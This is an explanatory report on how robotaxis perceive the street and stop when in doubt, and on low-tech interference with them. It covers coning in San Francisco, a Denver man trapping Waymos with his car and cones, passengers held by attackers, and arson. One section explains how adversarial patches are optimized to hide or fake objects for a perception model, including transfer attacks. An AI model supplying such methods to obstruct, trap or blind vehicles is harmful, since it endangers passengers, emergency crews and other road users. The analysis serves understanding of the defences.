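# Low-tech interference with robotaxis and other automated perception in public

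## How a robotaxi perceives the street, and why it stops when in doubt

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. It finds its way with cameras and other sensors, and anyone on the street can interfere with those. In one method, called coning, someone sets a traffic cone on the car's hood, and the car stays put. Another method requires a computer and a fair amount of skill. An attacker calculates a pattern, prints it as a sticker and puts it on a stop sign, hoping that the car's software will fail to detect the sign and the car will drive on into the junction.

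Coning is a form of low-tech interference, which means stopping, misleading or blinding a machine with everyday means that need no knowledge of its software. The sticker is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimized to make a perception model err. A person who wants cars to run a stop sign can also cover the sign, with no computing at all. The worst outcome a patch might cause is therefore a poor measure of the danger it adds, even though running a stop sign sounds much worse than blocking a lane. A better measure is the patch's marginal danger, the harm an attacker could do with it beyond what the best crude method would achieve for the same goal. Estimating this requires knowing how these cars perceive the street and what they do when perception fails.

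Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American robotaxi service, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo says its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo made this comparison itself, but based it on crash reports that federal rules require it to file.

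### From the sensors to the brakes

The current Waymo system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 meters out, according to Waymo (2024). Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo (2026) describes what each sensor does. Cameras capture color and text, such as the red of a traffic light or the word on a sign. Lidar captures three-dimensional shape, and it works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar measures distance, speed and size, even in rain and snow. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

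This overlap is the main protection against occlusion, the blocking of part or all of a sensor's view. If mud covers a camera lens, lidar and radar help compensate while a built-in cleaning system tries to clear it. But lidar is poor at reading signs, even though it can detect a flat plate on a pole beside the road, and it can't tell a red light from a green one. The car relies on its cameras for signs and signals, and printed patterns can fool cameras.

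Between the sensors and the brakes lie several stages of software. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, describe the usual order:

- Perception models detect and label the objects around the car. A detector typically returns a position, a label and a confidence score for each object, and drops whatever scores below a threshold.
- Prediction estimates where each object will go next.
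- Planning computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law.
- Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

Some newer systems merge several of these stages into one learned model, but the order is still a good guide to where things go wrong.

An error early in the chain affects the later steps. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, the Cruise software had been tracking the pedestrian but lost the track during the first collision. It could not predict that a crash between two other road users would change where either of them went. It then registered "occupied space" with no reliable label. Cruise had cautiously programmed its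 cars to treat such space as a pedestrian, and the car did brake. But the hard braking command came about half a second after the pedestrian had entered the lane, and the car was still doing 18.6 mph at impact. Koopman connects the delay to a familiar trade-off in which waiting for certainty reduces needless braking but makes the car brake later when the hazard is real.

A stored map gives the car information that doesn't depend on what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo's cars match highly detailed custom maps against live sensor data to fix their exact position, Automotive Dive reported. Because a stop sign is a fixed object, a map from an earlier survey may already include its position. If it does, the planner can stop the car at the line even if the cameras miss the sign because of a parked truck, a vandal or a sticker. Software may also remember a sign it has detected until the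 car has passed the sign's position. With this technique, called spatial memorization, a sticker has to defeat the detector over most of the approach, not just for a few frames. Neither kind of memory helps with recent changes, so the car has to rely on live perception to detect a temporary sign or a lane that a road crew closed that morning.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot safely go on, it enters a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. This condition is usually a stop, and the car may pull over and switch on its hazard lights on the way to it. Tandon and colleagues spell out the underlying assumption that a car that moves less is less likely to hit something. The software measures its confidence in its detections, forecasts and plans, and low confidence can trigger this fallback.

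A toy calculation shows why designers lean so heavily toward stopping. Let $q$ be the probability, by the software's estimate, that somebody is in the car's path. Let $H$ be the cost of driving on if somebody is there, and $S$ the cost of stopping if nobody is. Driving on has an expected cost of $qH$ and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-q)S$, so stopping is the better choice whenever

$$q > \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

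If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of hitting someone is above roughly 0.1%. Real planners have many more options, such as slowing down to gain time and a better view. Still, a system with anything like this weighting will stop on weak evidence, which is easy to supply.

The policy can go wrong because $S$ is not always small. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that immobilizes itself to avoid a crash can raise the risk for everyone else, especially by obstructing ambulances and fire engines. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases caused an injury, but they took up crews' time and attention.

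A robotaxi can also injure someone while pulling over to stop. After the 2023 collision, the Cruise car came to rest with the pedestrian underneath it. Its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of the travel lane after a side impact. The car then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. The public version of the investigators' report is partly redacted, and the only reason it gives for the pull-over rule is the wish to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman suspects that months of public complaints about Cruise cars blocking lanes influenced the rule.

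### Remote assistance

Most stops end quickly, and sometimes a human helps. In remote assistance, staff at a distance advise a stuck robotaxi but do not steer it. The fullest public account is in letters that seven companies wrote to a US senator in early 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In Waymo's account, the car's software requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation. An agent answers a question or proposes a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. The software then checks the proposal against current sensor data and can reject it. Waymo says that in the great majority of cases, the software resolves the situation before the agent replies.

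Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is possible only because nobody watches the cars continuously. Driving them remotely would require nearly one person per moving car.

Delay is the other reason remote staff advise the car instead of steering it. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those in the Philippines. A remote driver would have to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the steering command to travel back, for a total of about 300 or 500 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 feet in 300 milliseconds and 22 feet in 500. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office produced after the letters, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving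 dangerous. Advice still works despite the delay because the onboard software keeps driving in the meantime and checks the advice when it arrives. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both say their cars can pull over unaided if the connection drops.

One exception is Tesla, which allows its remote staff to take direct control as a last resort. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when they take over, and they may not drive it above 10 mph. Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

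How well the car's software filters bad advice is disputed. All seven companies gave assurances that it would ignore dangerous suggestions, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The incident is good evidence that a remote agent's mistake can lead to a wrong maneuver on the road. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who supplies even one additional input to the driving may count as a driver.

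Cruise ran a similar arrangement in 2023. Staff at its Arizona center answered requests from cars in San Francisco, but they had no remote steering wheels and did not supervise the driving moment by moment. In the October crash, the pull-over began 0.05 seconds after the car had stopped, so the car was already dragging the pedestrian before anyone in Arizona could have intervened.

A remote adviser cannot lift a cone off a robotaxi's hood or move a person out of the road, so someone has to go to the car. The same is true when a car stops in a bad place without anyone interfering with it. In early 2026, a Waymo stopped in the roadway near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds. The officer, in contact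 with Waymo, needed nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car by hand, and parked it in a garage. Waymo said the episode took under three minutes.

### How an adversarial patch is computed

A cone exploits the car's tendency to stop when in doubt, while an adversarial patch targets one component, the perception model. The maker of a patch adapts the method engineers use to train such models. Engineers show the model labeled pictures, measure its error, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The patch maker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the patch's colors to increase the error.

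A pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to fail outdoors, because a moving car views the sign from changing distances and angles and in whatever light there is. So the maker averages the error over many simulated views and looks for the pattern with the highest average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[\, L\big(f(A(x,p,t)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

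The symbols mean the following:

- $p$ is a candidate pattern, in effect a list of the colors of all its dots, and $p^{*}$ is the best one found.
- $P$ is the set of patterns allowed, for instance those of a certain size in colors that a printer can reproduce.
- $x$ is a picture of a street scene, drawn from a collection $X$.
- $t$ is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, drawn from a range $T$.
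- $A(x,p,t)$ is the picture $x$ with the pattern $p$ pasted in as it would look under conditions $t$.
- $f$ is the perception model, and $f(\cdot)$ is its output for a picture.
- $y$ is the correct output, for example "stop sign, here".
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from $y$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the scenes and conditions, and $\arg\max$ picks the pattern that makes this average largest.

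A computer starts from an arbitrary pattern, works out which small change to each dot would raise the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

A hiding attack makes a real object, such as a stop sign, go undetected. The loss rises as the detector's confidence in the sign falls, and once that confidence is below the threshold, the sign drops off the list of objects sent to the planner. An appearing attack makes a system detect an object that is not there. To do this, the attacker replaces $y$ with a chosen false output and minimizes the loss.

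The usual procedure needs the weights of $f$, which robotaxi companies don't publish. An outsider therefore has to use a transfer attack, computing the patch on another model and hoping that both models share the same weakness. The formula also leaves out the lidar, the map and the planner. A pattern can score very well on $f$ and the car may still stop at the line, so tests on production cars are more informative than scores on test images.

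### Stopping without need, and driving on

A robotaxi can harm people on the street in two ways, by stopping when it doesn't need to or by driving on when it should stop. Unnecessary stops mostly cause obstruction and delay, while failures to stop mostly cause collisions. A sudden stop can also cause a crash behind the car, but the two failures differ enough in cause and consequence that a comparison of methods has to treat them separately.

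Robotaxis sometimes keep driving when they should stop, even without an attacker, as recent recalls show. Some Waymos that had stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on faster roads, a Waymo might slow but not stop when it detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a freeway lane closure, The Washington Times (2026) reported, even though a single cone on the hood holds a car in place.

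Closed lanes remained a problem into the autumn. Rivers counts eleven incidents between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas. A second recall, on the same day as the one for closed lanes, covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

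NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the spring's construction-zone problems. The software might fail to recognize the zone, a perception error, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, a planning error. A patch can directly cause only the perception error.

It is also easier to make a car stop without need than to make it drive into a solid obstacle. Almost any object in the wrong place will push $q$ over the low threshold for stopping. To make the car hit an obstacle, an attacker would have to hold $q$ below that threshold while cameras, lidar and radar all sense the same object. Signs are the exception, because most stretches of road have no stop sign, so a missed one doesn't register as uncertainty. Unless the map or the cross traffic gives the car a reason to stop, it will drive on, whether the sign was hidden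 by a computed pattern or a coat of paint.

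## Traffic cones: San Francisco in 2023 and Denver in 2026

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis by setting traffic cones on their hoods. The group, which campaigns against cars and for walking, cycling and public transport, had staged street pranks before. According to Mission Local (2023), it first drew attention in 2021, when the city wanted to open the Great Highway to cars. The next year, members stood in front of vehicles parked in the bike lanes of Valencia Street, holding signs that read "So sorry, just a minute." They also put up about two dozen homemade signs at easily missed bus stops, many of which the transit agency took down.

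The group complained mostly that robotaxis obstructed other vehicles. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the group's accusations that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were a "surveillance nightmare". City agencies had made some of the same complaints. The fire chief had logged 66 incidents since May 2022 in which cars ran over hoses, blocked engines or entered active fire scenes. Robotaxis also caused 12 reported incidents on the city's transit system between September 2022 and March 2023, including one in which a car stopped just in front of a light-rail train.

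Safe Street Rebel kept its own list of hundreds of near misses and blunders, none involving a cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). Its members also objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. Manissa Maharawal of American University, who studies protests against the tech industry, told KQED that residents had very little say when companies tried out new products on their streets.

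### The Week of Cone

On July 5, 2023, the group announced a "Week of Cone" in a video that invited people to put cones on empty robotaxis. It chose that week because the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, was due to vote on July 13 on whether Waymo and Cruise could offer paid rides throughout the city at all hours. One of the group's posts drew about 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews.

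A Mission Local reporter went out with four members on the night of July 8. They set off from Duboce Park on bicycles at about 9:30 p.m. with cones in their front baskets. Within 45 minutes they had coned a Waymo and a Cruise, which stopped in the middle of Steiner Street. They stopped another Cruise at Fell and Baker streets at 10:40 and went home at 11. They collected stray cones from around the city and said they never took one marking a hazard.

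The group's rules were to leave cars alone at bus stops and in the middle of intersections, and to cone only empty cars. The last rule was hard to follow because robotaxis have dark windows. That night they tried to cone a Waymo with a passenger inside, who swore at them. Afterwards they agreed to call out "clear" before approaching a car.

On its best night that week, the group stopped about 10 cars, and on some nights it stopped the same Cruise car more than once. Members estimated that a company crew could arrive in as little as 10 minutes. If each of the 10 cars was stopped for 10 minutes, the two companies lost a combined total of less than two hours of driving time. This estimate fits Cruise's view, reported by Taylor, that the campaign had little impact on its fleet.

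Besides being out of service, a car stuck in the middle of a street delays everyone behind it, and a delayed ambulance matters far more than a missed fare. San Francisco's transit agency said it did not endorse any action that might increase the number of disabled robotaxis, and in the same statement it repeated its own concerns about them. The group's rules kept the harm down, but the technique itself does not limit where a car gets stuck, and someone who wanted to do harm would have no reason to follow the rules.

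Waymo called coning vandalism and said it would notify the police of any interference with its cars. Cruise said that deliberately obstructing its vehicles risked causing congestion for residents. The police had not told Mission Local whether coning was a crime, and the group asked KQED for anonymity because it didn't know either.

The commission approved the expansion in August by three votes to one. According to KQED, Waymo then had a permit for 250 cars and ran about 100 at a time. Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 at night, until one of its cars collided with a fire truck that month and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made it halve its fleet. So during the Week of Cone, the two companies had perhaps 400 cars out on a typical night, and four people on bicycles could stop only a tiny share of them.

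The campaign brought the opposition a great deal of publicity but failed in its immediate aim. Fortune (2024) reported that by February 2024 Waymo was offering rides around the clock across San Francisco. Cruise lost its California license in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a crash, not because of the cones.

### Why a cone on the hood held a car

Journalists gave two explanations for why cones stop the cars. According to the NPR broadcast carried by Wyoming Public Media (2023), which described a problem of occlusion, the cone "confuses the car's sensors and shuts it down". Mission Local described a process of recognition, in which Waymo and Cruise cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency, so the software detects the cone correctly and stops because of what cones usually mean.

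Neither company answered KQED's question about why a cone could disable its cars. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the activists' understanding of how the cars operate was incorrect, but the article does not include a correction. The spokesperson may have been rejecting the emergency theory, the sensor theory or the idea that a cone disables a car at all, so the denial is weak evidence against any of them.

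KQED describes two masked people setting a cone on a car's hood, after which its side lights began flashing orange and it stayed where it was. A car whose computer had shut down would be unlikely to do this, so the software was probably still running and had entered a minimal risk condition. The group also stopped one Cruise car twice in one night. It had resumed driving in between, so the first cone had done no lasting damage. The lights alone don't show whether the software stopped the car because it had detected a cone or because it had lost part of its view.

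Some geometry helps. Waymo and Cruise both mounted their main lidars, and many of their cameras, on the roof. Suppose that a roof sensor sits 2 meters above the road and that the tip of the cone is 1.7 meters above the road and 1.5 meters in front of the sensor. These are round numbers for illustration. The line of sight over the tip drops 0.3 meters for every 1.5 meters forward, so it reaches the ground at a distance of

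$$\frac{2.0}{0.3/1.5} = 10 \text{ meters}.$$

Beyond 10 meters, the sensor has a clear view of the road over the top of the cone. At 5 meters, its line of sight over the cone is 1 meter above the road, high enough to hide a toddler but not an adult's head and chest. The hidden area is narrow, and a sensor mounted off to one side would cover some of it. A camera lower on the car could lose much more of its view. Even so, a cone on the hood hides far too little to blind a car with overlapping sensors.

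If the software stops whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 0.1%, as in the earlier toy calculation, even a small blind spot could stop the car, because it might hide a small child. The blind spot may therefore have contributed, particularly since a person had been standing right beside the car a moment earlier.

The explanation that the car recognizes the cone needs fewer assumptions. When a detector finds a cone directly ahead, it passes it to the planner as an obstacle, and the planner normally steers around it. But a cone on the hood moves with the car, so it stays directly ahead whichever way the car turns, and the planner can't find a path past it. Cruise's cars treated unidentified occupied space as a pedestrian, so any solid object resting on the hood could keep them stopped, even if the software did not identify it as a cone.

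Cones also seem able to stop a car without touching it. Westword reported that in August 2026 a Waymo got stuck in the middle of Colfax Avenue in Denver, among cones marking real lane closures. Nobody had put anything on the car or covered its sensors. The car was newer than the 2023 Waymos, and the layout of the closure may have confused its planner more than the cones themselves did. Still, the incident makes it more likely that the San Francisco cars stopped mainly because they recognized the cones, though blocked sensors may have contributed.

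An experiment could test whether a cone on the hood immobilizes the car by blocking its sensors or because the car recognizes it as a cone. A tester could place a plain cardboard box of the same size on the hood, and then a flat picture of a cone that hides almost nothing. If only the box immobilized the car, the special meaning of cones would be irrelevant. If the picture did, blocking the sensors would be unnecessary, and an attacker could stop the car without an optimized adversarial patch.

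Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that ordinary objects on the road could cause abrupt halts and other dangerous behavior. Wan's research attributed this partly to developers programming the software to be as conservative as possible, because safety violations are very serious. As a result, a car may fail to drive normally even when it is safe to go on. Wan worked with open-source data, not Waymo's or Cruise's own software, so the research supports the general mechanism but can't show what happened in a coned car's software.

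Whatever the cause, the car stayed put until somebody took the cone off. Remote assistance could not remove it, so the companies sent crews. Any passerby could presumably have removed it in a few seconds.

The cone worked on cars from two companies that had developed their software separately, and the activists had access to neither system. Doing the same with a computed pattern would require a transfer attack that worked on both systems. An optimized patch meant to stop a car where it stands would have to improve on a cone, which is free and takes seconds to place.

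### Whether coning still works

Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, so the question now mostly concerns Waymo. It is unclear whether a cone on the hood still keeps a current Waymo from moving, and whether the company has changed its software to prevent this.

People kept putting cones on robotaxis after the Week of Cone in 2023. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged Walker Reed Quinn over four incidents involving Waymos, which Hoodline (2025) says escalated from placing cones on the sensors to stomping through windshields while passengers were inside. These incidents don't establish how long the cones held the cars, or whether the cars would have driven off if left alone. They are also a poor test of the original trick, because Hoodline describes the cones as being on the sensors, not the hood.

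Part of a fix looks simple. Software could check whether a cone keeps the same position relative to the moving car, as one on the hood would, and if so, stop treating it as a sign of a closed road.

Deciding what to do about a cone on the hood is harder than detecting it. Even a car that detected the cone correctly would have good reasons to stay put for a while. The cone might slide off at speed and land in front of a cyclist, and while it stayed on, it would hide a small patch of road from the sensors. The person who put it there may also be standing next to the front wheel. After waiting, the car might creep to the curb to clear the lane, but pulling over is dangerous when the software is wrong about what is near the car, as the dragging of the pedestrian in 2023 showed. Better recognition would probably make a coning shorter and less disruptive, but the car might behave much the same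 for the first few seconds.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in a 60-square-mile area of Denver in September 2026. By late November, police were looking for a man with a ponytail and a beard who had been trapping its cars and throwing eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes his method, based on the police report. He pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, which stops. He then sets orange cones around it, throws eggs and drives away. Sometimes he gets out to throw the eggs, and sometimes he throws them from his seat.

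A Waymo investigator told police that the company had recorded 30 such incidents, seven of them in October, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work*. The count is Waymo's own, and the company has an interest in the police taking the matter seriously, but its cars carry many cameras, and police have photographs and video of the man.

Police had still not publicly identified him. The Corolla belongs to a company that rents cars to rideshare drivers, and Tangermann suggests that the man may resent the competition, though the car's ownership is weak evidence of his motive.

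The reported cost is small, but it isn't clear what it covers. Tangermann mentions the seven eggings in October and then says that "the incidents" cost Waymo roughly $2,000 in total. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, writes that Waymo paid up to $2,000 to clean the egged cars, but doesn't say how many. The cost per incident is about $290 if the figure covers only October, or about $67 if it covers all 30 incidents. Stumpf adds that Waymo had to take the affected cars out of service. If the $2,000 is only for cleaning, it excludes the lost fares and the delays to other road users, which nobody has priced.

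The Denver District Attorney's Office declined to bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman Matt Jablow told *The Denver Post*. *Denver's Mystery Egg Bandit Keeps Trapping Waymo Cars* (94.5 The Buzz, 2026) adds that the office called the incidents a civil matter. Waymo disputes that there was no damage, citing cleaning bills and the time its cars spent out of service. Its spokesperson, Dan Mahoney, said that vandalism of any kind was unacceptable and that the company would support whatever steps officers thought appropriate.

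The prosecutors' reason covers what the eggs did to the cars but not the blocking, which is the part that affects everyone else on the street. A man who boxed in a bus or a delivery van 30 times would also have caused little physical damage, but a driver inside could have complained about being trapped.

Jablow also told the news site *Denverite* that the office was collecting evidence of potential damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the behavior. As of December 3, according to Stumpf, officials were still looking into whether the man had committed a crime worth prosecuting. Mayor Mike Johnston made light of the affair, saying that despite "a few expected hiccups" the cars were "a good egg".

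San Francisco's prosecutors treated Quinn, whose attacks did far more damage, very differently. SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one count of vandalism causing less than $400 with prior convictions. The office also said it would ask the court to keep Quinn in jail until trial. The comparison is only rough because California and Colorado have different laws. But on either reading of Waymo's $2,000, the average cost of a Denver egging falls below California's $400 threshold. If prosecutors measure the offense by repair costs, they have little to charge when an attacker only stops cars and dirties them.

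### Cones on the car and cones around it

In Denver, the man first blocks the lane with the Corolla, which would stop a careful human driver too. The cones then close the gaps through which the Waymo might have steered around it. The eggs could dirty a sensor, but they play no part in stopping the cars, which he has already trapped when he throws them.

A cone on a hood, as in San Francisco, does not mark a closed road, so software that treated it as one was making a mistake that better software might avoid. In Denver, the cones stood on the road around a car, which normally does mean that the car shouldn't drive there. Tangermann says that Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as no-go zones, and the Denver cars applied this rule correctly. The cones were real, but the man had no authority to close the road, and even perfect recognition of cones would not detect that.

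If the software disregarded cones that look suspicious, the cars would make fewer harmless stops in Denver but more dangerous errors elsewhere. The same company recalled its cars in June 2026 because several had driven into freeway construction zones, where there may be workers on foot.

By the earlier toy calculation, if driving through a genuine closure is a thousand times as bad as waiting at a fake one, the software would have to be about 99.9% sure that the cones were fake before driving on.

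A Waymo car would rarely have grounds to be so sure that a coned closure was fake. Stumpf reports that Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If its cars met one genuine coned closure every 1,000 miles, which is only a guess, they would meet 40,000 in ten weeks. Compared with the 30 traps in Denver, that is about 1,300 genuine closures for every fake one.

The software would also have evidence besides the cones. A man getting out of a Corolla to set them down is much more typical of a prank than of roadworks. If such a scene is 100 times as likely at a fake closure as at a genuine one, the odds of a fake rise from 1:1,300 to 100:1,300, but the probability that the cones are genuine is still about 93%. Plumbers, tow-truck drivers and people who have just had a crash all put out cones from ordinary vehicles. Evidence about this particular man would be far stronger, since Waymo has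 footage of him and police have identified the Corolla, but it would help only until he rented another car or someone else copied him.

Even if a robotaxi could identify the egg thrower with certainty, it should not move while he is on foot beside it, because the Corolla is in front of the car and he may step in any direction. It should wait whether or not the cones are fake. The same applies when other people approach a stopped robotaxi. Motor1 describes a long standoff in Austin that blocked a lane of downtown traffic, during which a bystander put a cone in front of the Waymo.

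The best chance of improvement comes after the man has driven off. A remote agent watching the car's video could probably tell a prank from roadworks within seconds and propose a path between the cones. The car's software would then have to accept a route that crosses what its detectors mark as a closure. Neither Tangermann nor Stumpf reports how long the trapped cars stood in Denver or who cleared the cones, so how much time remote help would save is unknown. It would not prevent the initial stop, because a car parked across the lane is enough to cause one.

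## People who block or attack driverless cars, alone and in crowds

A person can hold a Waymo in place by standing in the road, without the Corolla and cones that the man in Denver uses. Residents of Chandler, a city near Phoenix, were doing this by 2018, the year after Waymo began testing its vans there. One August evening, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, police found a drunk man standing in front of a van. He told them he was sick of the vehicles driving in his neighborhood. The Waymo employee on board declined to press charges and said the company would rather stop sending vans to the area. The police gave the man a warning.

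KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019) reported that Chandler police had confirmed at least 21 attacks on Waymo vans between 2017 and the start of 2019. The vans had a backup driver at the wheel, so they were not yet robotaxis. People threw rocks, slashed a tire and threatened an employee with a length of pipe. One resident drove a Jeep head-on at a van, forcing the van to stop abruptly. Another pulled a gun on a backup driver and later received a year of supervised probation, according to Phoenix New Times. The newspaper also learned of attacks in neighboring Tempe, which the Chandler count does not include.

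Some of these people explained their actions. The man with the gun said he despised the cars and cited the pedestrian a self-driving Uber had killed in Tempe in March 2018. The Jeep's driver and his wife said a van had nearly hit their ten-year-old son and that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a test. San Francisco's cone campaigners made much the same complaint five years later.

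### Passengers held in stopped cars

After Waymo removed its backup drivers, anyone who blocked a car could also hold its passengers there. On September 30, 2024, a San Francisco passenger who gave her name as Amina V. posted a video of this happening to her on Mission Street. While her car waited at a red light, a man stood in front of it. He left and returned with a second man, and they demanded her phone number. She repeatedly asked them to move. The car stayed put for a few minutes, and its screen showed a message like "We will help you shortly."

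Amina V. told KQED that after the men moved away, the car remained stalled until she pressed the support button. Staff asked whether she was all right and whether she needed the police, and the car began to drive during the call. It may have been waiting for a remote agent's advice, or the software may have needed longer to detect that the road was clear. Support staff called again near the end of the trip, and hours later they offered her at least one free ride.

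The attack on Doug Fulop in January 2026 was more violent. He was riding home at night in San Francisco with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming at them. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a New York Times story republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The man was also trying the doors, so Fulop did not think it was safe to get out and run.

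The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone, but said the company would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. The passengers couldn't drive the car themselves because the software doesn't allow it. After about six minutes, bystanders had begun cheering the man on, which distracted him. He wandered far enough away for the car to drive off. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

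On May 9, 2026, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco. One grabbed the bumper, and the car did not move. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the men climbed on the car and smashed its windows, and remote support declined Watson's request to move it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes, that the windshield shattered in front of Watson, and that he had no way to sound the horn. Barmann does not describe how the attack ended. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

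Waymo's advice to passengers dates from at least February 2024, when it wrote to a couple whose car had stopped because a man was trying to cover its sensors. It told the couple that riders should stay inside until a member of Waymo's team arrives, unless there is "an urgent need to exit", as Pena reported in *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (2024).

Two incidents support this advice. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. They gave up after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told the Times that a human driver might have panicked and made matters worse. Getting out can also be dangerous. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* mentions a group of women who could not get back into their Waymo after stepping out while men were jumping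 on it.

But locked doors protect passengers only as long as the windows hold. Fulop believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hammering on one window instead of switching between windows. Watson's attackers did break the glass, and support staff still gave the same answer Fulop had heard in January.

### The fires in Chinatown and Los Angeles

A crowd can do much more damage than one or two people and is even harder for a car to escape. On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo and broke its windows. Someone set off fireworks inside, and the car burned. Fortune reported that firefighters had heard around ten people took part. A video shows others cheering as someone swings a skateboard at the windows.

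Nobody was in the car, and police received no reports of injuries. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024), investigators identified a 14-year-old suspect, and prosecutors filed charges.

The largest attack came on June 8, 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against raids by the federal immigration agency, ICE. Some of the protesters attacked a row of Waymos parked downtown. They broke windows, cut tires, painted slogans against ICE on the cars and started fires. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reports that five cars burned. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) gives Waymo's count of at least six damaged cars. The passengers had already got out, and no riders or employees were hurt.

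Waymo responded by removing its cars from downtown and disabling their ability to drive back in, according to 404 Media's *Waymo pauses service in downtown LA neighborhood* (2025), but it kept running elsewhere in the city. This was the same response as in Chandler, on a larger scale. Withdrawing is probably the safest thing an operator can do once it knows where a hostile crowd is, although everyone in the area then loses the service.

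The fires also endangered people outside the cars. All of Waymo's cars are electric, and the heat set off thermal runaway in their batteries, a reaction in which a failing battery heats itself further. Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) reports temperatures above 1,000 degrees Celsius. The burning batteries gave off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that damages the lungs, and the police warned people to keep away. Mathews cites analysts' estimates of $150,000 to $200,000 per car, which would make the five burned cars worth between $750,000 and $1 million.

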